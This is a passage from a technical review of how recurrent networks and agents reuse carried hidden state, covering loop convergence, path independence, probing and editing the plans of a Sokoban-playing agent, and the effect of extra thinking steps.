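The second loop is sluggish. Like the simple recurrent unit that was slow to recover from a reset, it moves only 10% of the remaining way at each pass. Designers sometimes make a loop take smaller steps on purpose, a technique called damping that *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) describes. Damping leaves the fixed points where they were, but the loop may take longer to reach them. Starting at a distance of 1 from the right answer, the sluggish loop gets this far in eight passes:

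| Pass | Distance to the right answer | Distance to the state after pass 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0 |

The right-hand column falls smoothly to zero even though the loop has covered only 57% of the distance. The column must end at zero because it measures the distance to wherever the loop stopped. Squaring the distances, as Dang and Rawlinson do, makes the loop look even more settled, with a value of only 0.002 after pass 7.

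Suppose a door has just shut, and the agent takes the right detour only if its state is within 0.2 of the new answer. After eight passes, it still makes the wrong move. If it carries its state forward, the next eight passes reduce the distance to 0.19 and it makes the right move. If it starts again at a distance of 1 each time, it never makes the right move. Carrying the state therefore helps, even though the curves for the first move after the door shuts are identical.

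HRM-Agent's reset variant can't be this slow, because it starts afresh at every step and still finds near-optimal paths. The variant with a carried state might be slower, since it has to find a route from a fresh start only at the beginning of an episode and can finish later computations over several moves.

### Loops that never settle

One improvement is to run the loop much longer than usual and measure distances to its final state. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which describes a language model with an inner loop, uses the state after 128 passes as its reference point. This method would reveal the slow loop, but it assumes that the loop eventually settles.

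Some recurrent networks do not settle at a fixed point. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined two networks that had learned to solve 9-by-9 mazes. They ran each network for 3,400 passes and analysed the last 400. PI-Net settled at a fixed point on every maze. DT-Net did so on only 15 of the 100 mazes of the size it had trained on, and on none of the larger ones. It usually alternated between two states, including on 79 of the 9-by-9 mazes and all 100 of the 39-by-39 mazes.

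DT-Net alternated between two states but still solved every test maze when given enough passes, because both states produced the same path. PI-Net settled but got some of the largest mazes wrong. Knutson and colleagues point out that a rule that stops the loop when the state barely changes would never stop DT-Net. The distance from each state to the final state would also alternate between zero and some fixed value, even though the answer had stopped changing.

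*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared the states of four language models with their states after 128 passes. Three settled quickly, but Ouro's state kept changing, so for a model like Ouro, pass 128 is as arbitrary an endpoint as pass 8.

Fast convergence can also be a bad sign. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a Sudoku solver that feeds the puzzle into each pass at an adjustable strength. At 0.47, the strength set by training, the plain loop reached a stable fixed point on 91% of puzzles. Above 0.7, it converged within a few passes to a single fixed point that no longer solved the puzzle, yet it would look better on a plot of distances than it did at 0.47.

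HRM has similar problems. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tracked its Sudoku answers across segments. On hard puzzles, the error typically stayed flat for many segments and then suddenly fell to zero, so stopping the loop when progress stalled would have ended it too soon. Sometimes the state settled on a wrong answer. On very easy puzzles, HRM often reached the right answer and then moved away from it, and it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this instability.

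In one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped two attractors, states that pull in others nearby. One gave the right answer and the other a wrong one. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started nearer to the right attractor, but when it started nearer to the wrong one, it stayed there for many segments or never left.

When a door shuts, a carried state starts near the old route. If that route is still an attractor, the agent may stick to it when a fresh start would have found the detour. The agent would also look very consistent on Dang and Rawlinson's plots. They also worry that fast convergence could reduce the variety of states early in training, and suggest carrying the state forward only some of the time. HRM-Agent's short paths suggest that it doesn't get stuck often in these mazes.

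### Does the starting state affect the final one?

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a loop path independent if it ends up doing the same thing wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly replacing x with (x + 1)/2 approaches 1 from any starting number, whereas repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that always depends on the start. A loop that never settles on a single value is also path independent if it always ends in the same cycle.

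They measure this with an "asymptotic alignment score":

1. Run the loop on two inputs from the usual starting state, and keep the two final states.
2. Run it again on both inputs, starting each from the other's final state.
3. For each input, calculate the cosine between its two final states, and average the results.

A score of 1 means that the starting state made no difference to the direction of the final one. As a harder test, Anil and colleagues also searched for starting states that would lead the loop as far astray as possible. They compared networks on 13-by-13 mazes and on a task of reporting, at each position in a string of 64 bits, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even:

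| Task | Network | Score | Accuracy | Score from the worst start | Accuracy from the worst start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes | Path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Bits | Path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Bits | Path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The score doesn't depend on how far the loop has settled in training. On mazes of the size used in training, one maze network was still changing by 11.83 per pass and another by 1.4, but they scored 0.96 and 0.99, and both solved more than 99.9% of these mazes.

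If a path-independent loop runs for long enough, its final state depends only on the current observation. Starting from a carried state can then reduce the number of passes needed but can't change the agent's move, so the agent can reuse computation but not information. In a T-Maze, such an agent would forget the signpost. An agent can remember it only if the loop is path dependent or stops before the starting state has lost its influence.

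Training may affect which kind of loop an agent develops. Anil and colleagues made networks more path independent by starting half of the training examples from random noise, which also improved accuracy on harder problems. If HRM-Agent's reset variant gets a new random vector at every step, its training is similar. The carried-state variant also starts from many different states, but most of them come from almost the same maze, so it gets little practice recovering from a state that belongs to a very different maze.

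Rodrigues and Kang tested the original HRM with such a state by replacing one part of its state with the corresponding part from another puzzle, using 250 pairs of puzzles for each task. On mazes, swapping in another maze's z_L at the fifth segment or later reduced the share of valid paths from 92% by 43 to 56 percentage points. In a separate test, setting z_L to zero for one segment never reduced the share by more than 4.5 points. On Sudoku, z_H was the important part. Swapping in another puzzle's z_H at the fifth segment reduced the share of correct cells from 78% to 18%, and the answer shifted towards the other puzzle's constraints.

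After a swap at the fifth segment, HRM still had 11 segments in which to recover. If Rodrigues and Kang made the swap only once, as their description suggests, HRM didn't recover, and its loop is strongly path dependent for these starting states. But HRM normally resets its state for each new puzzle, so it had never trained on starting from another puzzle's state. HRM-Agent's carried variant has trained with states from slightly outdated mazes and may recover better.

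### Warm starts in a language model

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* comes closest to a fair comparison between carried and fresh starts. Its language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally starts its inner loop from a new random state for each token. The researchers also tried a warm start, in which the loop begins from the final state for the previous token. They didn't retrain the model, so both kinds of start used the same weights.

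The model stopped looping when its predicted probabilities for the next token barely changed between passes, with a standard measure of the difference falling below 0.0005. A warm start reduced the average number of passes by one or two. Unlike HRM-Agent, this model could stop early and skip the remaining passes.

Stopping early is only useful if the answers remain good. With fresh starts, it lowered the model's score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56. A warm start might still meet the threshold too soon, because predictions also change little from pass to pass when the loop updates slowly. The model is a transformer, so even a fresh start can use stored activations from earlier tokens. The saving in passes therefore measures what the last state adds to those activations, and an agent without them might gain more from a warm start.

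### Counting passes until the action stops changing

The same approach would work for HRM-Agent. An investigator could take one trained network with a carried state, record the environment steps from many episodes, and run the inner loop on each recorded observation, starting it from several different states. Each run should go well past the loop's usual length, say to 64 passes, using the output layer to get the preferred move after each pass. For each starting state, the investigator would record how many passes it takes before the preferred move stops changing.

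This measure doesn't depend on the scale or direction of the hidden state, and it works for a loop like DT-Net that alternates between two states with the same answer. It can also lead to very different conclusions than distances do. On mazes, Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's share of valid paths rose from 25% after the first segment to 89% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. The answer had largely stopped improving before most of its 16 segments ran. If HRM-Agent also finds its move this quickly from a fresh start, carrying the state can't save much computation.

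The output layer reads z_H, which changes only once per cycle, so the investigator can either count whole cycles or run an extra high-level update to read off each intermediate answer, as Wang and colleagues did. If two moves are equally good, switching between them shouldn't count as a change. The investigator should also check the final move against the shortest path, since a loop can settle quickly on a wrong answer.

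The choice of starting states determines what the comparison can show:

| Starting state | What the carried state's advantage over it measures |
|---|---|
| A random vector, as at the start of an episode | The total head start |
| The final state from an unrelated maze | The value of information about this maze, beyond starting from a familiar kind of state |
| The final state from the same maze with a different goal | The value of work towards this goal, beyond a stored map |

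HRM-Agent is unusually well suited to this test because it begins every episode from a random vector, at a random place in the maze. Its training therefore includes choosing moves from a fresh start in situations much like those later in an episode, which reduces the distribution shift that fresh mid-episode starts often cause. States from other mazes and goals are less like the starting states used in training, so a slow recovery from them could partly reflect disruption.

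The investigator should also sort the door changes by whether they affect the shortest path, which is easy to compute in mazes this small. A stored route and a stored map then lead to different predictions:

| Change since the last step | If the state holds a route | If the state holds only a map |
|---|---|---|
| None | The carried start saves many passes | It saves few, because the agent has to search again |
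| A door away from the route shuts | It still saves many | It saves few |
| A door on the route shuts | It saves few or costs extra passes | It saves about as many as when any other door shuts |

Doors that open a shortcut need a category of their own, because an agent could sensibly keep its old route for a while.

Finally, the investigator can reduce the number of inner steps the agent takes before each move and compare carried with fresh starts at each setting. Path length is a better measure than success rate, because an agent allowed 80 moves for a ten-move route can waste many and still arrive. If the agent's paths are equally short with two inner steps from a carried state and eight from a fresh one, carrying the state saves six inner steps per move. If the agent needs eight inner steps from either state, the shorter distances on Dang and Rawlinson's plots don't correspond to any saving.

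## Decoding the hidden state and editing it

Counting inner steps can show that a carried state saves an agent work, but not what the state contains. To find that out, an investigator can decode a particular fact from the state, then edit the state to see whether the agent acts on that fact:

1. Choose a fact that has a known value at every recorded step, such as which way a signpost pointed or where the agent will push a box.
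2. Record hidden states over many episodes, train a probe to predict the fact from them, and test the probe on other episodes.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the current observation alone, as a baseline.
4. Change the hidden state so that the probe's prediction switches to a different value, then let the agent act.
5. Check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match, and whether it does so more often than after an equally large change in a random direction.

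The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the fact instead of reading it from the hidden state. If a hidden state held only a copy of a maze, a large enough network could learn to find routes from it, even though the agent had planned nothing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes on language models for this reason. It also tests each probe only on questions left out of its training, because states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. States from one episode of a game are strongly correlated too, so a probe tested on steps from its own training episodes could score well by identifying the episode.

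The choice of episodes can also make probe results misleading. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) used probes to measure how much agents had learned about the hidden states of small automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states. On ten automata, the probes scored too well because the agent visited some states far more often than others, a problem revealed by data from random play. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference.

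### Information about beliefs

Under partial observability, the belief is an obvious thing to look for in the hidden state. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate Q-functions, then measured the mutual information between the networks' hidden states and the correct beliefs. Mutual information is zero if two variables are independent, and it detects any kind of dependence, whereas a linear probe detects only linear dependence.

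In the T-Maze, Lambrechts and colleagues could compute the belief exactly. In another task, the agent climbs a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude, and there they approximated the belief with a cloud of sampled positions. They then trained a separate network, T, to give high scores to a hidden state h and a belief b from the same moment, and low scores to mismatched pairs. Its scores provide a lower bound on the mutual information:

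I(h; b) ≥ E_matched[T(h, b)] − log E_mismatched[exp T(h, b)],

where E is an average over pairs. The better T becomes at telling the pairs apart, the closer the bound gets to the true value.

A T-Maze with a 50-square corridor has 102 possible situations before the agent turns, because the agent can be in any of 51 places and the treasure can lie up or down. The hidden state can therefore carry at most log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits of information about the situation. In the best agents, it carried about 6.5 bits. On a direct walk to the junction, the current observation supplies only about 0.3 bits, because all the corridor squares look alike, so nearly all the information in these hidden states came from earlier steps.

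But only one bit of this information is about the signpost, and the other 5.67 are about the agent's position. Lambrechts and colleagues note that no network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return, but a network that counted its steps perfectly and forgot the signpost would also have more than 5 bits. The agent can see the junction, so it doesn't need to know its position to turn correctly. The network probably tracks position because the discounted value of the treasure depends on the agent's distance from it. Estimating the information about the signpost separately would show whether the network had retained what it needs to turn correctly.

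Networks with more information about the belief also tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.82 on this T-Maze and between 0.55 and 0.60 on the three other main tasks. Part of this correlation may arise because each agent generated its own histories. An agent that stays near the start encounters fewer situations, which lowers its maximum possible mutual information. Running all the networks on the same recorded histories would remove this effect.

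In another experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four randomly drifting numbers that the agent could observe with some noise but that did not affect the reward. As training went on, the hidden states held less information about these numbers and more about the maze. Better agents finish sooner, which gives the numbers less time to drift, but both trends continued long after the agent had learned to play optimally. The network therefore seems to have learned to discard information it didn't need. This doesn't show whether the network acts on the information it keeps. Editing the hidden state could test that, and a linear probe, unlike mutual information, gives a direction along which to edit it.

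### Sokoban and the DRC agent

The most detailed work of this kind uses Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board at every step.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no model of the game in which to try out moves. Each of its layers is a convolutional LSTM, whose cell state is a grid that matches the board and holds 32 numbers, or channels, for each square. An update applies the same weights at every square and combines information from that square and its neighbours. The DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs all of them three times per environment step:

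s_{t,0} = s_{t-1},

s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n-1}) for n = 1, 2, 3,

s_t = s_{t,3}.

Here i_t is the encoded board, and s contains the cell states and outputs of all three layers. The first line is the carried state. The top layer's output also feeds into the bottom layer at the next inner step. Each layer receives a summary of its own output across the whole board, so information doesn't have to travel one square at a time.

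Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million environment steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for 2 billion steps, after which it solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones.

### Reading a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues looked in the agent's hidden state for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers played out each episode before labelling its steps. Across the whole board, the decoded directions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

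For each value k, the probe calculates a score w_k · g, where g is the 32 numbers at that square in one layer's cell state and w_k is a learned vector. It predicts the value with the highest score. Most squares are "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues instead used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five values. These averages come from their published scores for each value:

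| Fact and input to the probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's moves, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's moves, 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes, 3-by-3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

A one-square probe has only 160 weights and applies the same ones at every square, so it can't be solving the puzzle on its own. A larger patch improves the baseline much more than the probes on the hidden state. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

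They also tried to decode the plan as a list of moves, using probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes read the entire cell state of a layer and had 10,240 weights, but beat the baseline only slightly. The agent stores its plan as a map, so an investigator who tried only these probes might have wrongly concluded that it had no plan.

A low probe score is thus weak evidence that information is missing. For example, Conrad and colleagues found lower probe scores after interruptions, which could mean that the drone's network had lost facts about the task or was encoding them differently. Training a new probe on states recorded after interruptions would help distinguish these explanations.

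### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent acts on this map, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for the value they wanted to the cell state at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k.

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The routes are for the agent in "Agent-Shortcut" levels and for a box in "Box-Shortcut" levels. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had moved past that point. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

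There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. These are the percentages of successful edits, with the results for random vectors of similar length:

| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, probe | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, probe | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

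In five of the six comparisons, random vectors sent the agent or the box the long way about 30% of the time, presumably because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. Their success rate varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. The best evidence for boxes is in layer 3, where the probe's vectors worked 80.6% of the time and random ones almost never did. In layer 1, the probe's vectors beat random ones by only 25 percentage points.

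Leaving out the "never" edits reduced success much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes' routes. The agent's choice of path therefore seems to depend heavily on which squares it has ruled out.

Disruption is a less plausible explanation when an edit improves the agent's play. Bush and colleagues built another 200 levels in which the agent always failed because it pushed a nearby box onto a target and blocked a corridor it needed later. They edited the state to indicate that the agent would walk into the corridor or push the box out of the way, and the agent then solved levels that it had failed before. In layer 2, edits to the agent's path were highly successful, but edits to the box's direction did no better than random vectors.

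Weak edits had little effect, while strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range and succeeded less often. Editing more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong. An investigator should therefore try a range of strengths, choose one using some levels, and report the results on different levels.

### Decodable facts that the agent may not use

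In the 2025 version of their study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. Their edit makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's vector and h is the activations at one square. For example, if p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the score p · h is 3. To raise it to 13, the formula adds (1.2, 1.6). Adding the whole vector p, as Bush and colleagues do, would raise the score to 28. The formula also leaves the state alone if the score is already high enough. When a probe had several possible directions, Taufeeque and colleagues set the scores for the other ones to zero.

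They counted how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended. The "best case" counts a success if any of the three alternatives works:

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect of edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

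The next-box probe predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's moves, yet editing the hidden state along its direction almost never changes which box the agent pushes. The agent may not store "next box" as a separate fact that it uses. If the hidden state contains the routes and the agent's position, the next box follows from them, so a probe can detect it as a by-product of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect something similar of a probe that reads the whole board and explains at least 97.7% of the variance in the agent's value estimates. That probe probably counts the squares the agent still plans to visit, which is related to value because a longer route means more penalties.

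Failed edits are ambiguous too. Changing one square leaves the rest of the plan in place, and Taufeeque and colleagues think this contradiction may cause the network to malfunction. The probe's vector might also represent a feature that only correlates with the fact in the training data. The next-box result therefore shows that the agent doesn't use the information in the way the edit assumes, but the agent might still use it in another way.

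The best-case scores are consistent with the agent resisting edits that would get a box stuck, but also with edits failing at random. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced these scores because the agent seems to resist such edits, so a fair test should include at least one harmless direction. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87% of the time, and the actual figure was 82.5%. For the next-box probe, the rate expected by chance is 15.6%, and the actual figure was 15.1%.

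Both groups edited the hidden state to change the direction of the agent's moves, with success rates of up to 98.8% for Bush and colleagues and 7.1% for Taufeeque and colleagues. Their tests were very different. Bush and colleagues edited whole routes, step after step, in simple levels with an obvious alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, on hard levels where most changes of direction would be mistakes. The two groups also used different agents. Interpreting such a success rate requires knowing how much worse the edited moves are than those the agent would otherwise make.

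A probe can successfully predict future behaviour without having found a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which looks for future events in the hidden states of language models, notes that decodable information about the future may simply be useful for the current prediction. In Sokoban, editing the future box directions represented in the hidden state changes what the agent does, which is good evidence against that explanation.

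### Old plans and new ones

All the main probe results come from the end of an environment step, after the network has processed the current board three times. A plan decoded at that point might be left over from earlier steps, or the network might have just made it. The baseline, a small linear probe that reads only the board, can't distinguish these cases because it can't compute a plan that the network's many layers could compute from the same board.

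A plan that an investigator can decode and edit may exist for only one environment step, since researchers have decoded and edited plans in networks that carry no state between steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a residual network of this kind, and a probe decoded its future box pushes with an F1 of 84.5, close to the DRC's 86.4. The comparison is rough because the two probes had different inputs and test levels. Even 50 steps ahead, the probe predicted the stateless network's box pushes with about 80% accuracy, against more than 90% for the DRC. Bush and colleagues also trained a stateless network and could steer it by editing its plan, most successfully in its first layer.

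In the DRC, s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, so each step starts from the state that the probe read at the end of the previous step. Because one move changes the correct labels for only a few squares, most of the decoded plan still applies to the next board. The carried state therefore contains a plan, but the network could still compute a new one without using it.

A cleaner design takes three readings for the same board:

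| When to probe | What the reading measures |
|---|---|
| As the carried state enters the step, before the network processes the board | The plan left over from earlier steps |
| After the usual inner steps from the carried state | The plan the agent acts on |
| After the same number of inner steps from the state that begins an episode | The plan the network can make from this board alone |

If the plan from the fresh start is as good as the plan the agent acts on, the network could have made it within the step, and carrying it over from earlier steps saves little. If the fresh plan is clearly worse and the plan entering the step is already good, the carried state probably supplies what the fresh start lacks. The DRC begins every episode from a fresh state, so that state is a normal input, although boards with several boxes already on targets are more typical of later steps, when the state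 is no longer fresh.

The labels record what the agent did with its state intact, so a fresh copy might plan an equally good route that gets scored as wrong. To avoid this, the investigator can let the fresh copy play on and label its states with its own moves, or use levels with only one good solution. Training a separate probe on fresh states would also help, in case the network encodes its first rough plans differently. Plans improve over the first few steps of an episode, which already suggests that a single step is often too short to make a good one.

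Changing the board partway through an episode makes old and new plans easier to tell apart. Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned route in five examples, and each time the agent found another way over the following steps. In five other examples, they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route for a box. The agent switched to the shorter route in three of these and kept its old plan in two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching.

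An outdated plan is good evidence of reuse if the network would have found the better plan from a fresh start. The two cases where the agent kept its old route suggest reuse, but the network might have missed the short route anyway. Running a fresh copy of the network, with no memory of earlier steps, on the board after the wall had gone would test this. These cases were hand-picked, so measuring how often the agent keeps an old route would take a larger set of levels.

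### How firmly the agent holds its plan

Bush and colleagues renewed their edits to the short route at every environment step. These edits show that the agent's choice depends on the plan in its state when it acts. They don't show that the plan lasts, because an agent that planned from scratch at each step would receive the same edit each time and could respond in the same way. Their stateless network, which can't carry information between steps, did respond to the edits.

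The agent's behavior after the edits stop is more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually made a better one and followed it. On a nearly empty board, for example, they used edits to steer a box along a route for four steps. The agent complied, then switched to a shorter route on the fifth step.

The agent was more committed to a route when two were equally good. In one level, it normally walked right for three steps, then turned round and went left. After an edit to its hidden state on the first step alone, it followed the right-hand path to the end. The edit must have left something in the hidden state that kept the agent on course, because the unedited agent also moved right and still turned back. This rules out the explanation that the edited agent carried on only because its new position made the right-hand route shorter.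 This is only one level, but it is closer to evidence of a persisting plan than thousands of edits that the researchers repeated at every step.

An edit to the hidden state could fade even if the agent is reusing a stored plan rather than planning afresh. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let recurrent agents repeat the same maze or game many times without clearing their memory. The hidden states settled into repeating loops and soon returned to them after a disturbance to either the hidden state or the environment. In untrained networks, small disturbances grew. A network that stores its plan robustly might therefore repair an edited square using the rest of the plan, which would look much like planning again from the board.

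A single edit to the state as it enters a step would help separate these possibilities. The investigator would use levels with two equally good routes, choose the one the agent was not going to take, and edit every square on both routes so that the new plan is consistent. Reading the plan after each of the three inner steps, before the agent moves, would show whether the edit persists as the network processes the current board. Running the network on a recorded sequence of boards would then show how long the edit lasts when it can't change the agent's position, which could otherwise reinforce the new plan. Random edits of the same size would provide the control.

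If the old plan returned within one environment step even after such a thorough edit, the network would probably be rebuilding it from the board. If the agent kept the new plan for many steps and dropped it only when the investigator opened a shorter route, it would be carrying a decision that the board alone doesn't determine. Taufeeque and colleagues' examples are tentative evidence for the second pattern. Their later work on path channels, the parts of the state that hold these routes, makes more precise edits possible.

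## Giving the agent extra steps before it acts

An investigator can also test for reuse by giving the agent n thinking steps before it acts, which doesn't require reading or editing the hidden state. In a thinking step, the agent receives the same observation again and the environment ignores the action it chooses. The agent then plays normally, and the investigator checks whether it does better than it does without thinking steps.

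The test rests on four premises:

1. At every thinking step, the network receives exactly the same observation, and no other outside input that changes, such as its previous action or a clock.
2. Its weights stay fixed.
3. Its computation involves no randomness.
4. Its only remaining input is the state carried over from the previous step.

The agent receives the same observation x at every thinking step, so if its output changes from one step to the next, the change must come from the carried state. The state after n thinking steps is s_n = F(s_{n-1}, x). An agent that resets its state to s_0 before each step computes F(s_0, x) every time, so its output never changes. Many agents choose their actions at random from a set of probabilities, which can also make actions differ between steps, so the investigator should either compare the probabilities or have the agent always take the most probable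 action.

A changed output shows only that the output depends on the carried state. If the agent also plays better, its state must have gained something useful. On a fully visible task, that gain must come from further computation, because seeing the same board again provides no new information.

### More puzzles solved

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced this test for one of three signs of planning, alongside generalising to new situations and learning from little data. They replaced up to ten of a trained Sokoban agent's actions at the start of each episode with actions that had no effect. Five DRC networks, tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, improved by about 5 percentage points. An ordinary LSTM, which also carries its state between time-steps, did not improve. Carrying state allows a network to build on earlier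 computation, but the network still has to learn to do so.

The choice of levels probably makes the effect look larger than it is on average. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues generated new levels and kept those that a small DRC, trained with its state reset at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. This DRC still solved about 95% of ordinary levels, so most Sokoban levels don't require carrying state from one step to the next.

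Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on 50,000 medium levels. This was the first version of the study in which Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues decoded the agent's plans, and it used the same DRC(3,3). With six thinking steps, the agent's success rate rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. That was the peak, and longer pauses of up to 16 steps, the most they tried on these levels, brought no further improvement. The overall gain of 4.7 points conceals larger changes in both directions:

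| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with more reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with less reward | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times, with the same or more reward | 15.14% |
| Unsolved both times, with less reward | 1.36% |

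The result changed on at least a third of the levels. If the agent chose its actions partly at random, two runs without thinking steps would also differ, but gains and losses would be about equal. Here the agent gained three levels for every one it lost, so the extra steps must have improved its play.

Much of the improvement came from avoiding hasty pushes. In one level, the agent normally pushes the wrong box first and then can no longer get another box to its target. After six thinking steps, it pushes the boxes in an order that works. On average across the newly solved levels, the agent took longer to place the first three boxes than it had without thinking steps, but placed the fourth sooner.

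Harder levels seem to need more thinking steps. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps after which the agent first solved them, and found that the later groups had longer optimal solutions. The number of positions a standard search program had to examine was a much weaker predictor of the steps needed, perhaps because the agent searches differently. The researchers also replaced the agent's output layer so that it could play levels larger than any in training. One of these levels required 128 thinking steps, but the agent solved another with up to 16 steps and failed with 32 or more.

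### What happens to the plan

Decoding the agent's plan shows that the plan improves during the extra steps. Bush and colleagues held their DRC still for five thinking steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra inner steps on the first board. The probes' macro F1 rose over these inner steps in all three layers, for both the agent's own moves and the box pushes. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found the same with their agent. They also measured the length of its plan by adding up the connected chains of predicted pushes that start at boxes, and these chains grew considerably over the thinking steps.

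The F1 score measures how closely the decoded plan matches the agent's eventual behaviour, because the labels come from what the agent did after it finished thinking. The score would also rise if the agent gradually settled on a bad plan, so a rise does not by itself show that the plan is getting better. Playing out the plan decoded after each thinking step, to see whether it solves the level, would measure quality directly. For now, the evidence that the plans improve comes from the higher success rate.

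Their residual network, which carries no state, served as a control. Its decoded plan did not improve over successive environment steps, because the network computed it from scratch each time. A DRC(1,1), which has one layer and makes a single pass per environment step, did improve its plan over thinking steps. It has no inner loop to refine its plan within a step, so it has to build the plan up across environment steps.

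The clearest evidence about what the agent computes comes from a set of levels that Bush and colleagues designed with a corridor. One box and its target are at the far end, and a second target is in the entrance with a second box beside it. The obvious first move pushes this box onto the nearby target, which blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To avoid this, the agent has to work out that it will need to go through the entrance later. There were 80 levels for each length of corridor:

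| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Every four additional squares required one more thinking step (three inner steps). In the decoded plans, a path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent changes its first move once the path reaches the entrance. This fits the finding by Taufeeque and colleagues that their DRC extends a path by only a few squares per inner step.

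A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' blog post summarising their work, asked whether the extra steps might simply act like a deeper feedforward network that extracts more complex features from the board. In a sense they do, since running the same layers repeatedly is equivalent to running a deep network whose layers share weights. This matters for whether the agent is searching, which the corridor levels give some evidence for, but it matters less for whether the agent reuses earlier information. The later layers of this "deeper network" run at later environment steps and can only build on the earlier layers through the state carried between steps.

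Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans were easier to decode also tended to solve more additional levels when given five thinking steps. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the results from the corridor levels.

### Walking in circles

Forced thinking steps show what the agent can do with extra time, but it might never use its state this way in ordinary play. The best evidence that it does is what Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call pacing. The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. After merging overlapping cycles, they counted 13,702 on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps of an episode.

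Pacing is useful only if the agent carries state between time-steps. When the agent returns to its starting square, the board looks exactly as it did before, so a stateless agent that always takes the most probable action would repeat the same circle forever. A stateless agent that chose at random might leave the circle by luck, but it would be no closer to a solution. If an agent with no randomness completes a circle and then does something else, its carried state must have caused the change.

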